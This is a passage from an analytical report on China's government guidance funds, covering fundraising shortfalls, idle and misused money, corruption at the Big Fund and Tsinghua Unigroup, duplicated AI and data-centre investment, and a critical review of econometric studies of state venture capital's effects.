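| Early 2020 | Luong and colleagues | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 trillion raised (43%) |
| 2021 | Wei and colleagues | 1,849 | 10.18 | 26% of funds had reached their target |
| End of 2024 | Wang | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 trillion committed (62%) |

All three counts use Zero2IPO data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure different things, since Wang counts commitments and leaves out infrastructure vehicles. The rise from 43 to 62 percent may therefore exaggerate the improvement. Some improvement is consistent with Wei and colleagues' figures for individual years, in which the proportion of funds reaching their target fell from 2012 to 2018 and then began to recover.

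The record looks worse when measured by the number of funds than by the amount of money, because some of the largest funds had no trouble raising capital. The Big Fund's first phase raised almost 19 billion yuan more than its target of 120 billion.

The shortfall was worst in the north-east, China's old industrial region, and in the west. A private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that governments in coastal provinces such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu can arrange up to 70 percent of a fund's target, while some northern governments may contribute only 10 percent and leave the manager to raise the rest. Managers therefore have to raise the most outside money where there are the fewest investors and promising companies. Another executive complained that inland officials "always ask" about a fund's investments, which also makes it harder to attract good managers.

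A change in national policy made fundraising harder everywhere. Before 2018, the first executive said, a manager with a local government's endorsement could easily borrow from state-owned banks. Beijing then set out to reduce debt in the financial system, and regulators restricted this lending and the use of banks' investment products to finance guidance funds.

When local leaders change, some funds are abandoned because the new leader does not want responsibility for a predecessor's fund and starts another one instead. Wei and colleagues compare these funds to white elephant construction projects.

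### Money that sat idle or went elsewhere

Wei and colleagues found that only 633 of the 1,849 funds, or 34 percent, had made an investment by 2021. The National Audit Office, which checks the Chinese government's accounts, found far less inactivity. It reported in 2018 that 6 of the 36 funds it sampled in 11 provinces had never invested.

Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap between two-thirds and one-sixth. The auditors examined provincial venture capital funds, while most funds in the database belong to cities and districts, which tend to have less money and fewer companies to choose from. Zero2IPO also relies on public records, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some investments. The true share of inactive funds is probably between the two figures.

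Guizhou, a poor south-western province that wanted to become China's centre for big data, has one of the most striking idle funds. In January 2016 its capital, Guiyang, and a national insurance investment fund launched the Big Data Industry Fund, which they expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Wei and colleagues write that the insurance fund contributed 20 to 30 billion in the first two years, though such a wide range looks more like a planned amount than money actually paid. The province's leader, Chen Min'er, who had championed the strategy, left for Chongqing in July 2017. Wei and colleagues could not find any investments by the fund up to 2021.

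Tencent, Huawei and Apple store some data in Guizhou, drawn by cheap electricity, a mild climate and government support. But the companies that use the data are mostly on the coast, and local factories had little need for data services, so there were few start-ups for the fund to invest in.

Provincial auditors have also found guidance fund money put to the wrong use. Luong and colleagues cite a 2016 audit in Shandong, which found that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance fund capital had gone into uses such as asset management products and entrusted loans, which a bank makes on a client's behalf. In Zhejiang's Kaihua county, a manager used a sub-fund of 91 million yuan to buy shares in companies that already traded on a national over-the-counter market. These investments count as waste even if they earned a decent return, perhaps a better one than start-ups would have, because a local government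 doesn't need a guidance fund to make them.

In Dalian, auditors reported in 2019 that 11 of the 15 projects a sub-fund had backed fell short of expectations, and 8 were in court by the time the sub-fund withdrew. Eight court cases is a lot, although 11 disappointing projects out of 15 is not scandalous for a venture fund. More seriously, the auditors found that the city had not properly separated the fund's investors from its managers or linked the management fee to performance, so the managers had little to lose by choosing bad projects.

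Local audits like these prove that diversion happened but don't show how common it was, since auditors tend to report violations without saying how much money they checked. Even the 15 percent share that Wei and colleagues give for private capital in the 2016 national audit is uncertain. In Luong and colleagues' translation, only 15 percent of "funds in place" had raised social capital. "Funds in place" probably means money that had arrived rather than investment vehicles, in which case both versions describe the same 15 percent. But if the auditors were counting social capital, the truly private share may have been even lower.

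Efforts to prevent theft can leave more money idle. The first executive told Wei and colleagues that the anti-corruption campaign of China's leader, Xi Jinping, has made local governments wary of large investments. At the same time, Beijing has tried to discourage idle money, with Ministry of Finance rules in 2020 aimed at funds that stay inactive for long periods. In 2021 Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. Wei and colleagues infer that poorer cities must have many more such funds. That seems likely, but a disciplined investor would also close inactive funds.

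### Money stolen

The largest corruption scandal in the system involved the Big Fund, which Sino IC Capital manages. In July 2022 the Communist Party's discipline commission began investigating Lu Jun, who had run Sino IC Capital until late 2020. Wang Wenzhong, a partner at an associated fund, also came under investigation that month, and on 30 July the commission announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's former president, according to TechNode's *China's investigation into semiconductor Big Fund continues* (2022). The commission accused Ding of "serious violations of discipline and laws". South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* explains that this phrase usually refers to corruption. Ren Kai, a vice-president at Sino IC Capital, came under investigation in September.

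In January 2023 the party expelled Lu for taking bribes, embezzling funds and abusing state power. Expulsion is a party punishment that normally precedes a criminal trial. Cao reported in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft* that the authorities had not yet disclosed the results for Ding, Wang and Ren.

Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that had received money from the Big Fund, was convicted in the same crackdown. On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption and embezzlement (Caixin Global's *China sentences former chip magnate to death with reprieve for corruption*, 2025). The sentence becomes life imprisonment if he commits no new crime within two years, and the court also fined him 12 million yuan (The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair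 suspended death sentence*).

The court found that Zhao and an accomplice gained 470 million yuan of state assets by buying, at cut-rate prices, property that Unigroup should have owned. Zhao also had Unigroup buy services from the accomplice's company at far above the market price, which cost the state more than 890 million yuan, according to NDTV's *Zhao Weiguo, Ex-Chief of Chinese Chip Giant, Gets Suspended Death Sentence*. A listed company lost a further 46 million yuan, Lin reported in *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*.

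These sums come to about 1.4 billion yuan. Lin suspects that waste and corruption under Zhao cost much more. But even ten times that total, 14 billion yuan, would be only 7 percent of the 200 billion yuan that Unigroup owed when it defaulted, so theft cannot explain most of what went wrong there.

Corruption can cause larger losses than the sums in a verdict suggest. If a fund manager takes a bribe of 10 million yuan to invest 1 billion in a weak company and the money is lost, the court may count only the 10 million, while the fund records the 1 billion as an ordinary investment loss. Some of the apparently ordinary losses in the Big Fund's portfolio could have resulted from bribery, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

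### Tsinghua Unigroup's debts

Unigroup was founded in 1988 to commercialise research from Tsinghua University. Zhao's investment firm bought a large stake in 2009, and he became chairman a year later. Unigroup entered the chip industry in 2013 by buying Spreadtrum, a Chinese designer of telecoms chips, for $1.78 billion. It bought Spreadtrum's rival RDA the next year, and in 2015 it paid about $2.3 billion for 51 percent of a group of Hewlett-Packard businesses that sold servers and network equipment in China. The United States blocked its attempts to acquire the memory maker Micron and the disk drive maker Western Digital. In 2016 it founded the memory maker YMTC.

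Unigroup paid for this expansion largely with debt. In 2017 it reportedly received 150 billion yuan from the state-owned China Development Bank and the Big Fund, Lin writes. That is more than the Big Fund had raised in its first phase, so most of it must have come from the bank. Many of the new businesses used up cash without earning much, and in November 2020 Unigroup defaulted on a bond for the first time. In 2022 a government-led consortium took over the company, which had by then sold stakes in several of its businesses.

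Unigroup owed 200 billion yuan, but the loss is only the part that its creditors never recovered. Its subsidiary YMTC survived the collapse and could eventually be worth more than the losses on everything else Unigroup bought, although the creditors who lost money will not necessarily share in that value.

Zhao was both chairman and part-owner of Unigroup, which made heavy borrowing attractive. His firm would have shared the profit if the acquisitions had succeeded, but when they failed, lenders bore much of the cost. The government eventually let Unigroup default and replaced its owners, so state support had limits. Because Unigroup was a conglomerate that relied on loans, its failure is stronger evidence about state bank lending than about guidance funds.

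### Wuhan Hongxin's missing money

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC), a chip plant that the Wuhan government backed, had far less money than its plans required. Its founders launched it in late 2017 with a budget of 128 billion yuan (about 18.5 billion US dollars) to make 14- and 7-nanometre processors, which few companies had mastered. In November 2019 a local court suspended HSMC's right to use its land because of a dispute with an engineering company. In July 2020 a local government report put the funding shortfall at 112.3 billion yuan and warned that the project could stall. HSMC dismissed all its employees in March 2021.

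If the shortfall was 112.3 billion yuan, the project had raised at most about 15.7 billion yuan, or 12 percent of its budget. Calling Hongxin an $18.5 billion loss therefore overstates the loss roughly eightfold. Unpaid contractors may have lost more, while any sale of the land and equipment would have recovered something.

But the shortfall caused waste here, because a chip plant produces nothing until it is nearly complete. Wuhan would have lost less if the project had raised no money at all. A fund that raises an eighth of its target, by contrast, can still back an eighth as many start-ups.

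Hefei's memory plant succeeded and Hongxin failed, although both were large risks. One difference is that Hefei itself funded most of its plant's first phase, while Hongxin started building before it had raised most of its budget. An auditor could have spotted that funding gap in 2018 without knowing anything about chips.

### Duplicated AI projects

Projects can also lose money because too many places build the same thing at once. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese companies rushed to copy it. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, and Wang describes those of the smaller entrants as nearly identical. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called the contest "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power", though Baidu was competing and had a commercial interest in fewer rivals. The state did not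 fund all of the duplication, since the competitors also included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, large private companies that could pay for their own models.

Local governments were more directly involved in data centres. A national plan was supposed to send heavy computing work to western provinces, where power is cheaper. Developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, but many were outside those provinces. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, Wang reports, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

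A data centre running at 25 percent of capacity spreads the cost of its buildings and chips over a quarter of the work it could do, so each unit of computing costs about four times as much as at full capacity, not counting electricity. Demand may catch up, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, which leaves less time for that than a new railway would have. The scrapped projects are less of a worry, because little was lost if developers cancelled them before construction began.

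Chinese investors who fear an AI bubble also point to the roughly 80,000 AI companies that have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those companies ever had staff, investors or a product.

### Why cities copy one another

The copying starts when Beijing names a priority. Provincial and city governments change their funds' mandates to match it, private venture firms follow the state money into the field, and founders start companies there. The same thing happened before AI became a priority. A five-year plan named seven strategic industries in 2010, and a government researcher quoted by Luong and colleagues said Beijing did not expect every province to invest in all seven. But local governments believed that each industry they added would bring more central funding. By 2019 one western province had several funds for biotechnology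 and pharmaceuticals, and a city in central China had nearly ten for strategic emerging industries.

Many regions later set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies, so some managers invested in projects that barely met the definition of AI.

Following a national priority is also safer for the people making investment decisions. A former senior official said that state-owned investors face little blame for losing money in a guidance fund, because they were carrying out policy, but have to answer for losses in a commercial fund they chose themselves.

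A made-up example shows how building too many factories can make sense for each city. Suppose the country needs three factories, and ten cities each build one for 4 billion yuan, with the city paying 1 billion and its co-investors 3 billion. Three factories survive, each worth 10 billion, half to the city in taxes and jobs and half to the co-investors. Each city has a 30 percent chance of gaining 5 billion, an average of 1.5 billion, so it comes out 0.5 billion ahead on average. The co-investors lose an average of 1.5 billion per factory, and the country spends 40 billion to get 30 billion. Private investors who understood the odds would refuse to take part, but a state bank acting on instructions might agree, as might an investor whom the city had promised to protect from losses.

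The NDRC has told local governments to avoid duplicating one another's investments and has tightened approval for new data centres. The Politburo has launched a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for increasingly fierce competition over shrinking returns. Wang sees no meaningful results so far and reports that many observers doubt the state will enforce the policy, because excess capacity also helps it spread the technology.

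### When overbuilding could pay for itself

Defenders of overbuilding argue that when there are too many producers, they cut prices to win customers, which increases demand. The extra orders give suppliers the volume and experience to become cheaper and better. Most producers fail, but those that survive can compete anywhere.

Electric vehicles are the main precedent. About 500 ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained production licences. Roughly 400 closed once subsidies began to shrink and competition intensified in 2020. The survivors had very low costs. In 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars, selling about 38 percent more.

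Wang sees the same pattern beginning in AI. Competition among language models cut the price of using them by more than 90 percent. In the first half of 2025, models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens (fragments of text), nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. In February 2026, Chinese models for the first time processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies.

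These figures show that prices fell and use grew, but not that overbuilding caused much of the change. American developers also cut their prices steeply over the same years. BYD is a weak example of what the rush of new ventures produced, because it started making cars in 2003 and was not one of the 500. The rush may still have helped BYD by building up suppliers and forcing it to cut costs. The case for overbuilding depends on whether 500 ventures did this much better than 100 would have.

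The gains would also have to cover losses made years earlier. If investors lose 100 billion yuan today and could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, the country needs about 163 billion yuan of extra benefit in ten years to break even. Wang counts the electric vehicle companies that closed but not the money they lost, so that precedent doesn't show whether the policy's benefits exceeded its losses. Some of the benefit goes to foreign buyers when a Chinese company exports a car or an AI service below cost. Other countries can also block the exports, as Wang advises governments to do if they want to slow China's AI companies.

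The lasting benefit depends on what the money bought. When a car company goes bankrupt, the engineers and parts makers who learned their trade there can work for its rivals. An idle data centre benefits other firms much less, particularly if it was built with imported chips, because buying them gave Chinese chipmakers no practice.

Finally, failing companies have to close. The electric vehicle rush produced stronger companies partly because four-fifths of the entrants disappeared and the survivors gained their customers. When a city rescues a weak AI company or an empty data centre, it keeps prices below cost, and even the best companies may then never earn enough to repay what the country spent on them.

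## What statistical studies of funded firms and cities found

Audits and court cases cover particular funds, usually ones where something went wrong. Economists have studied funded companies more broadly by comparing thousands of them with companies that had private investors or none. Other studies compare whole cities. Most of these studies find that state funding is associated with some kind of growth, and several find that it is also associated with private investment. They disagree about whether the growth reflects better technology, and none fully separates the effect of the money from the effect of which kinds of firms receive it.

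### Funded firms were different to begin with

Fund managers don't choose firms at random, so funded firms would differ from others even if the money did nothing. Firms also choose their investors. In a field experiment, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (*Investing with the Government*, 2023) found that the average Chinese firm dislikes investors with government ties. Firms with better options may therefore turn down state money. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded firms can't separate these differences from the effect of the money, a problem called selection bias.

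The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose firms that took state money in 2016 had average sales of 100 million yuan beforehand and 180 million three years later, while unfunded firms in the same industry went from 60 million to 100 million. The funded firms end up 80 million ahead, but they started 40 million ahead. Their sales rose by 80 million and the others' by 40 million, so the estimated effect of the state money is 40 million yuan.

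This estimate is right only if the funded firms would have gained 40 million without the money, as the unfunded firms did. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage as the unfunded firms, about 67 percent, they would have reached 167 million on their own, and the money added only 13 million. Researchers test the assumption on earlier years. If the two groups moved in parallel before the investment, it is more plausible that they would have kept doing so without it. The test can't detect cases where a manager invested because a firm was about to win a large order.

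Many studies match each funded firm with an unfunded one of similar size, age and industry. Matching removes differences that show up in the data, such as sales, but not differences in founders' talent or political connections.

### State money in AI companies

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, assembled records of 1,863 Chinese government funds up to mid-2023. The paper describes 912 billion dollars both as the money invested and as the funds' total capital. The figure is probably total capital, because it equals about 6.4 trillion yuan, close to the amount that Wang counted as committed.

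Nearly three-quarters of the money went into other funds rather than directly into companies, so the economists traced it using shareholder records. They followed each stake from the government fund to the funds it had invested in, then to whatever those funds owned, and so on through four layers, stopping whenever they reached a company that made goods or provided services. This linked more than 90 percent of the money to companies, including 9,623 AI firms that received $184 billion between 2000 and 2023.

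The study classifies about 1.4 million companies as AI firms because their registered line of business includes terms such as machine learning, big data, robotics or automation. Very few of them ever had a venture investor. The study therefore compares firms with government investors, firms with private investors and a very large number of firms with neither, adjusting for each firm's founding year and province.

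Government funds picked firms that had produced less software than those private funds picked. Before their first investment, government-funded firms had produced about 1.1 more software products than firms without a venture investor, while privately funded firms had produced 3.1 more. By the end of 2023, these leads had widened to 7.4 and 17.6 products respectively. But output grew more after the investment at government-funded firms, by more than 500 percent, compared with about 400 percent at privately funded firms. Adjusting for age and earlier output hardly changes this gap.

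That advantage depends on the averaging method. The average firm in the whole sample had made 0.7 products at the start and 0.9 by the end. Adding the leads to these figures gives a government-funded firm that went from roughly 1.8 products to 8.3 and a privately funded one that went from 3.8 to 18.5. These are 4.6-fold and 4.9-fold increases, so the privately funded firm grew slightly faster on this measure. The study's own growth rates are averages of individual firms' rates, so a firm that goes from one product to eight counts for more than a firm that goes from ten to forty. Government funds hold more firms that started near zero, which may explain much of their lead. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, also notes that government-funded firms led in growth but not in total output.

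A software count shows that a firm is working and releasing products, which is evidence against the view that most of the money went to shell companies. But it counts a national face-recognition system the same as an attendance app for one school. A firm that spends four years on a single large language model could have a lower count than a contractor that registers a new version of one program for each client. The count also leaves out users, sales and quality. The study therefore supports the claim that government-funded firms release much more software than similar unfunded ones, but it doesn't show that they are good at AI.

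The study compares accumulated output rather than changes around the date of each investment, so it cannot show whether the money made firms productive or went to firms that were about to become so. Beraja and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, arguing that local officials know things about local firms that outsiders don't. Firms with a government fund from their own area had produced about as much software before the investment as firms whose government investor came from elsewhere, but by 2023 they had made about two more products, against an average of 19.5. Among firms with private funds, the advantage of having a local investor was about five products. Local government funding might also help because a city that owns part of a software firm can become its customer. Earlier work by three of the same economists found that government purchases of face-recognition software spurred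 innovation.

### Whether private money follows

Of the AI firms with government funding, 4,115 also had private venture investors, and in 71 percent of these the government invested first. Beraja and colleagues interpret the local government's stake as a signal to private investors who cannot judge an unknown firm in a distant province.

The study's evidence that government investment acts as a signal to private investors goes beyond timing. Among firms that had government money before any private money, 53 percent later attracted private investors. Compared with firms backed by a government elsewhere through an intermediate fund, the chance was 21 percentage points higher if the firm's hometown government fund had bought shares directly, and 17 points higher if a fund from elsewhere had done so. Direct purchases by hometown funds also made a bigger difference for firms with little software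 (23 points) than for firms with more (14 points). If state money alone attracted private investors, the route it took should have mattered less, so they seem to respond to an official decision to back a particular firm.

Private investors may follow the state into a firm for reasons unrelated to technology. They may expect a firm partly owned by the city government to receive contracts, permits and protection, and Beraja and colleagues accept that the value of connections, or outright corruption, may explain some of the private money. Investors may also have moved their money from firms without a government backer to firms with one, which would leave total private investment unchanged. Researchers can't detect such a shift from data on individual firms, but they might from data on whole cities.

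### Larger factories without clear gains in productivity

The evidence from manufacturing is less favourable. Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami (2022), in *How Do Industrial Guidance Funds Affect the Performance of Chinese Enterprises?*, applied difference-in-differences to firms founded between 2001 and 2015. They identified thousands of manufacturers with guidance funds among their owners, but few had published the accounts the method needs. They matched funded firms to unfunded ones of the same age, industry and ownership type and of similar size, which left 126 firms in each group.

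A year after investment, the funded firms' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, had grown about 60 percent more than those of the matched firms, and their workforces about 21 percent more. After two years the gaps were about 79 and 29 percent. Sales, sales per worker and the share of sales spent on research showed no statistically significant change. Kajitani and colleagues conclude that the funds made firms bigger without making them more productive or more innovative.

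Two years is a short time to judge a factory. A plant under construction adds machines and workers before it adds sales, so sales per worker should fall at first even if the project is sound. CXMT, for example, would have done poorly on this measure for years.

The finding on research spending is weaker still, and the data are too limited to show whether guidance funds raise it. The estimates use only 68 firms after one year and 32 after two. The one-year estimate is a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the share of sales spent on research, which would be large for a manufacturer, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of more than 5.

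State investors also look worse than private ones when judged by stock market listings. Zhang and Mayes (2018), cited by Kajitani and colleagues, studied Chinese venture deals from 1991 to 2010 and allowed for hidden differences between firms. Firms with state investors were 26 percentage points less likely to list successfully than firms with private ones. The state investors had tended to choose firms that were already likely to list, so a raw comparison would have made them look better. In AI, by contrast, Beraja and colleagues found that government funds chose firms with weaker records. Most of the deals Zhang and Mayes studied were made before the guidance fund boom, at a time when state-run companies chose the investments themselves.

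### Cities that had to replace their subsidies

Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, looked for an event that pushed some cities towards equity funds more than others, regardless of how well their firms were doing. They used the 2014 revision of the Budget Law, which made subsidies harder to pay in every city at once but left cities that had subsidised heavily with more to replace. They measured subsidies to industrial firms from 2011 to 2013 as a share of each city's economy and compared how heavy and light subsidisers changed between 2009 and 2021. Their data cover 415,662 venture investments, 107,109 of them by state investors.

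The table compares two hypothetical cities, one of which had subsidised its firms twice as heavily as the other. It shows the expected change in the heavier subsidiser after the reform, relative to the lighter one, based on the study's estimates.

| Outcome | Change in the heavier subsidiser |
|---|---|
| State venture deals | +30% |
| Private venture deals | +28% |
| New firms | −5% |
| Registered capital of new firms | +4% |
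| Firm closures | −5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Patent applications | +4%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Patents granted | +18% |
| Patent citations | +56% |

Cheng and colleagues see this as an improvement because equity investors are choosier than subsidy offices, so fewer weak firms start up, and the firms that do start have more capital and produce better patents. The private deals suggest that state funding attracts private investment.

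The main difficulty is that the cities that gained equity funds also lost subsidies, so the estimates combine the two effects. If the subsidies had paid for poor patents and hopeless start-ups, removing them would improve the averages even if the new funds achieved nothing. The size of the changes suggests that the loss of subsidies matters. The average city in the data had about 12,900 new firms and 10 state venture deals a year. For such a city, the estimates imply roughly 700 fewer new firms and three more state venture deals. Three deals can hardly have deterred 700 founders, many of whom would never have sought venture capital, but the end of subsidies could have.

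When the economists allow each province its own trend, the rise in patents granted is no longer distinguishable from zero, while the rise in citations remains. Citations measure quality better than patent numbers do, but they are very unevenly spread. The average city's patents drew 59 citations a year, and the highest figure for one city in one year was 17,782.

The rise in private deals is more convincing, but it occurred mainly in cities where private investors were already active or where state and private funds had often invested together. The study found no clear gain in the remaining cities. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds are most over-represented, relative to the number of AI firms, in poorer provinces with few private funds. So the places where state money is least likely to displace private money may also be where it attracts the least.

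### Fewer new firms as a sign of harm

*The Hidden Trade-off in Public Venture Capital*, by Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Virginia, followed 280 Chinese cities over 20 years and compared those that had set up a government venture programme with those that had not. Early-stage venture investment rose after a city started a programme. Zhang also finds that the total number of new firms fell, but regards this as damage. The published summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

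Zhang then separated industries that the government favoured from those it did not. New firms became more common in favoured industries and rarer in the rest. Fund managers often have legal protection if they lose money in an approved sector but face more liability in an unapproved one. In 22 interviews, investors, advisers and lawyers described private funds that had changed their strategies to match the state's priorities, partly in the hope of easier approvals and stock market listings. If Zhang is right, some of the private money that follows the state comes out of other industries.

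Whether a fall in new firms is harmful depends on which firms were never started. If they were weak ones, closures should fall too, since there would be fewer firms likely to fail. Cheng and colleagues estimate that closures fell by about as much as new firms, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question. Zhang's result for industries is harder to explain by the loss of weak firms alone, because there is no obvious reason why weak founders would all have been in industries that Beijing had not favoured.

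The two studies reach conflicting results on patents. Zhang finds fewer invention patents, which officials examine in substance, and more design patents, which they don't. Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison groups. Cities choose whether and when to set up a programme, and those that do may already have been losing ground, although Zhang tries to correct for this. Cities did not choose the Budget Law, but it cut subsidies as well as encouraging funds.

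A fall in patents isn't always a bad sign. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, examined national AI policies in 42 countries and found that inventors at first produced fewer patents, with fewer citations on average, but more novel ones. A fund that moved engineers to harder problems might have the same effect. The rise in design patents is more difficult to defend, because design patents cost little and help local governments meet targets.

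### Staying invested during the trade war

In 2018 and 2019 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 25 percent on Chinese goods. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, used these tariffs to compare how state and private investors behave in bad times. They followed 5,518 funds that had invested in manufacturing, and counted a fund as a state fund if governments owned at least 20 percent of it. They compared industries that the tariffs hit hard, such as electronics and cars, with less exposed ones, such as food and textiles.

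In industries exposed to the tariffs, the chance that a private fund would make an investment in a given quarter fell by about 2 percentage points, a steep fall given that the average chance was below 3 percent. The fall for state funds was at most about half a point and was not distinguishable from zero. State funds had no better prospects of selling their shares, since companies' chances of a stock market listing fell by about as much for both kinds of investor. The exposed and comparison industries had moved in parallel before the tariffs, which supports the comparison.

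A state fund that stays invested when private money leaves may be patient, backing firms that are still promising, or it may have a soft budget constraint and keep rescuing failing firms. The economists found that among firms in exposed industries, a doubling of earlier patent applications raised the chance of a further state investment by 3.6 percentage points, about a third of the average chance. This is some evidence for patience, because a fund that was only rescuing its failures would have no reason to favor inventive firms.

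State funds' steady support mostly helped firms that already had investors. The funds made fewer first-time investments in the exposed industries, so a young company looking for its first backer in 2019 gained little.

Start-ups in exposed industries also filed more patents if their city had more state venture money before the trade war. Each additional standard deviation of state venture money, a measure of how much cities typically differ, came with 3.6 percent more applications. The effect was concentrated in firms with private investors. Chen and colleagues suggest that these firms were competing for state funding and used patents to show their quality. They acknowledge that a government investor who can't judge inventions might encourage firms to file worthless patents.

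The exposed industries were also not chosen at random. They included six of the eight that Beijing had promoted under its Made in China 2025 plan, and officials may have told their funds to support those industries for other reasons. When the economists count funds with a government share of 10 percent as state funds, the fall in state investment becomes larger and statistically detectable, though still smaller than the fall in private investment. *Industrial policy in a new era* (2026), the version that the *Journal of Development Economics* published, contains the same main pattern.

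### Bank loans, joint deals and AI patents

Banks also seem to respond to state investors. *Government Venture Capital* (2026) uses a large Chinese commercial bank's records of firms and finds that those with government venture funding borrowed and invested more, while those with private funding showed no such pattern. Suppliers and customers of the government-funded firms also benefited, even without venture capital of their own.

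The paper calls this crowding in, but the term covers two different cases. A bank may lend more because it takes the state's stake as proof that a firm is sound, in which case the stake gave the bank information it lacked. Or it may lend more because it expects the state to rescue the firm, in which case the extra loan comes from a soft budget constraint and could go bad, as Tsinghua Unigroup's loans did. Borrowing looks the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to know how often the loans went bad to tell them apart. And since the state owns many of China's banks, more borrowing does not necessarily mean more private money.

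The order in which investors join also seems to matter. Xia, Hua and colleagues, in *Leading or facilitating?*, studied 13,475 small companies on China's third-tier share market between 2007 and 2021. Among firms backed by both state and private funds, those where the private fund led and the state fund followed were more likely to move up to a main exchange. The OECD's *What is the role of government venture capital for innovation-driven entrepreneurship?* similarly found that state-funded firms in its member countries do much better when private funds invest alongside. The advantage of private-led deals could reflect selection, however. Private funds choose to lead the deals they like best, so a state fund that follows them will hold good companies whether or not it contributes anything.

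State funds may also change what firms invent. *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* follows start-ups outside the core AI industry that raised venture capital between 2010 and 2019, and matches state-funded firms with privately funded ones. The state-funded firms went on to produce more AI patents. The gap was wider in the later years, when Beijing's AI policies were more developed, and narrower in more corrupt regions. Every firm in the sample had venture capital, so the study does not compare state-funded firms with unfunded ones.

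AI patents can increase because firms do more AI research or because they describe other work as AI. A maker of medical scanners, for example, gains by describing its image software as AI if its investor has orders to promote AI, and this incentive grew as policies promoting AI expanded. Chinese firms may have relabelled expenses in a similar way, since Kajitani and colleagues describe how reported research spending jumped around the thresholds that a 2008 tax reform had set for lower rates.

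Two further studies found gains for innovation or for companies. *Does governmental venture capital (GVC) advance green innovation?* uses 317,870 firm-year observations from 2009 to 2018 and reports that firms produced more green innovation after state investment and then received more private and state funding. The effect on innovation was smaller for start-ups. *Can Governments Foster the Development of Venture Capital?* (Fei, 2018) found that a central government programme drew in local private investors and doubled the number of successful companies. That study covers 1999 to 2013, when China had few private venture investors, so the same programme would probably have added less a decade later.

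### Where the studies agree and clash

| Study | Comparison | Innovation | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | AI firms with government, private or no venture funding | More software, from a low base | Private money usually came second |
| Kajitani and colleagues | Matched unfunded manufacturers | No clear change | Not studied |
| Cheng and colleagues | Cities with heavy and light earlier subsidies | More patent citations | More private deals |
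| Zhang | Cities with and without a programme | Fewer invention patents | More early-stage investment |
| Chen and colleagues | Industries with high and low tariff exposure | More patents near state funds | Private investors withdrew |
| *Government Venture Capital* | Firms with government and private funding | Not studied | More bank loans |
| *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* | Matched privately funded start-ups | More AI patents | Not studied |

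The most consistent finding is that state investment tends to come with more private investment or bank lending, although during the trade war state funds partly replaced private investors who had left. This makes it unlikely that state money simply displaced private money in China as a whole, but it doesn't rule out displacement between industries, which Zhang reports.

Cheng and colleagues find that state investors favour older firms with more registered capital, while Beraja and colleagues find that they favour firms with weaker records. Both findings can be true, since a ten-year-old automation company with plenty of capital and one software product would fit both descriptions. Such a company would not be the kind of young, risky firm that guidance funds are supposed to find.

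The studies disagree partly because they define a state investor differently. Chen and colleagues require a government share of 20 percent. Cheng and colleagues look for an ultimate owner with more than 25 percent. Beraja and colleagues trace money through four layers of funds, and Kajitani and colleagues count subsidiaries and their subsidiaries. A fund with a private manager and a city as a minority investor can therefore count as a state fund in one study and a private fund in another, which probably makes the two kinds of investor look more alike than they are.

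### The frontier and the cost

None of these studies measures progress towards the technical frontier, the best that any company in the world can make. Difference-in-differences compares one group of Chinese firms or cities with another, so the method can't detect anything that affects both groups equally. It would show no effect if funded and unfunded chip designers both halved their distance from the American leaders, or if both fell further behind by the same amount.

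The studies also estimate average effects, which suits a programme that helps many firms a little. In semiconductors, a few companies may account for nearly all the gains. Kajitani and colleagues' one-year estimate for sales rests on about 79 funded manufacturers. If one of them had increased its sales a hundred times as much as its matched partner, the estimated average effect on sales would have risen by only about 6 percentage points, because the study uses logarithms, which compress large values. A study could therefore correctly report that guidance funds have no effect on the typical manufacturer even if one of the funded firms had changed the industry.

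The studies do not calculate the cost of each gain, but Beraja and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Government funds put 184 billion dollars into 9,623 AI firms, or about 19 million dollars each. After adjustment for age and earlier output, these firms had each produced about 6.3 more software products than unfunded firms, or roughly 3 million dollars of funding per extra product.

This estimate assumes that the state's money caused the whole difference. If half of the difference would have happened anyway, each product cost 6 million. The funds also own shares whose value may lower the net cost, perhaps to nothing if the shares do well. Even an accurate cost would need to be compared with what the same money could have achieved as research grants or tax relief. Beraja and colleagues call for more evidence on whether the innovation justifies the investment and exceeds what other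 policies deliver.

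## What an experiment and contract terms show about risk appetite

Company records show which firms received state money, but not who turned it down. Colonnelli, Li and Liu ran an experiment with the fund managers who choose most of the companies that guidance funds end up backing. It tested whether managers who are good at finding young, uncertain companies want the state as an investor. This bears on risk appetite only indirectly, because a state that wants to back such companies needs those managers.

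### Rating investors who did not exist

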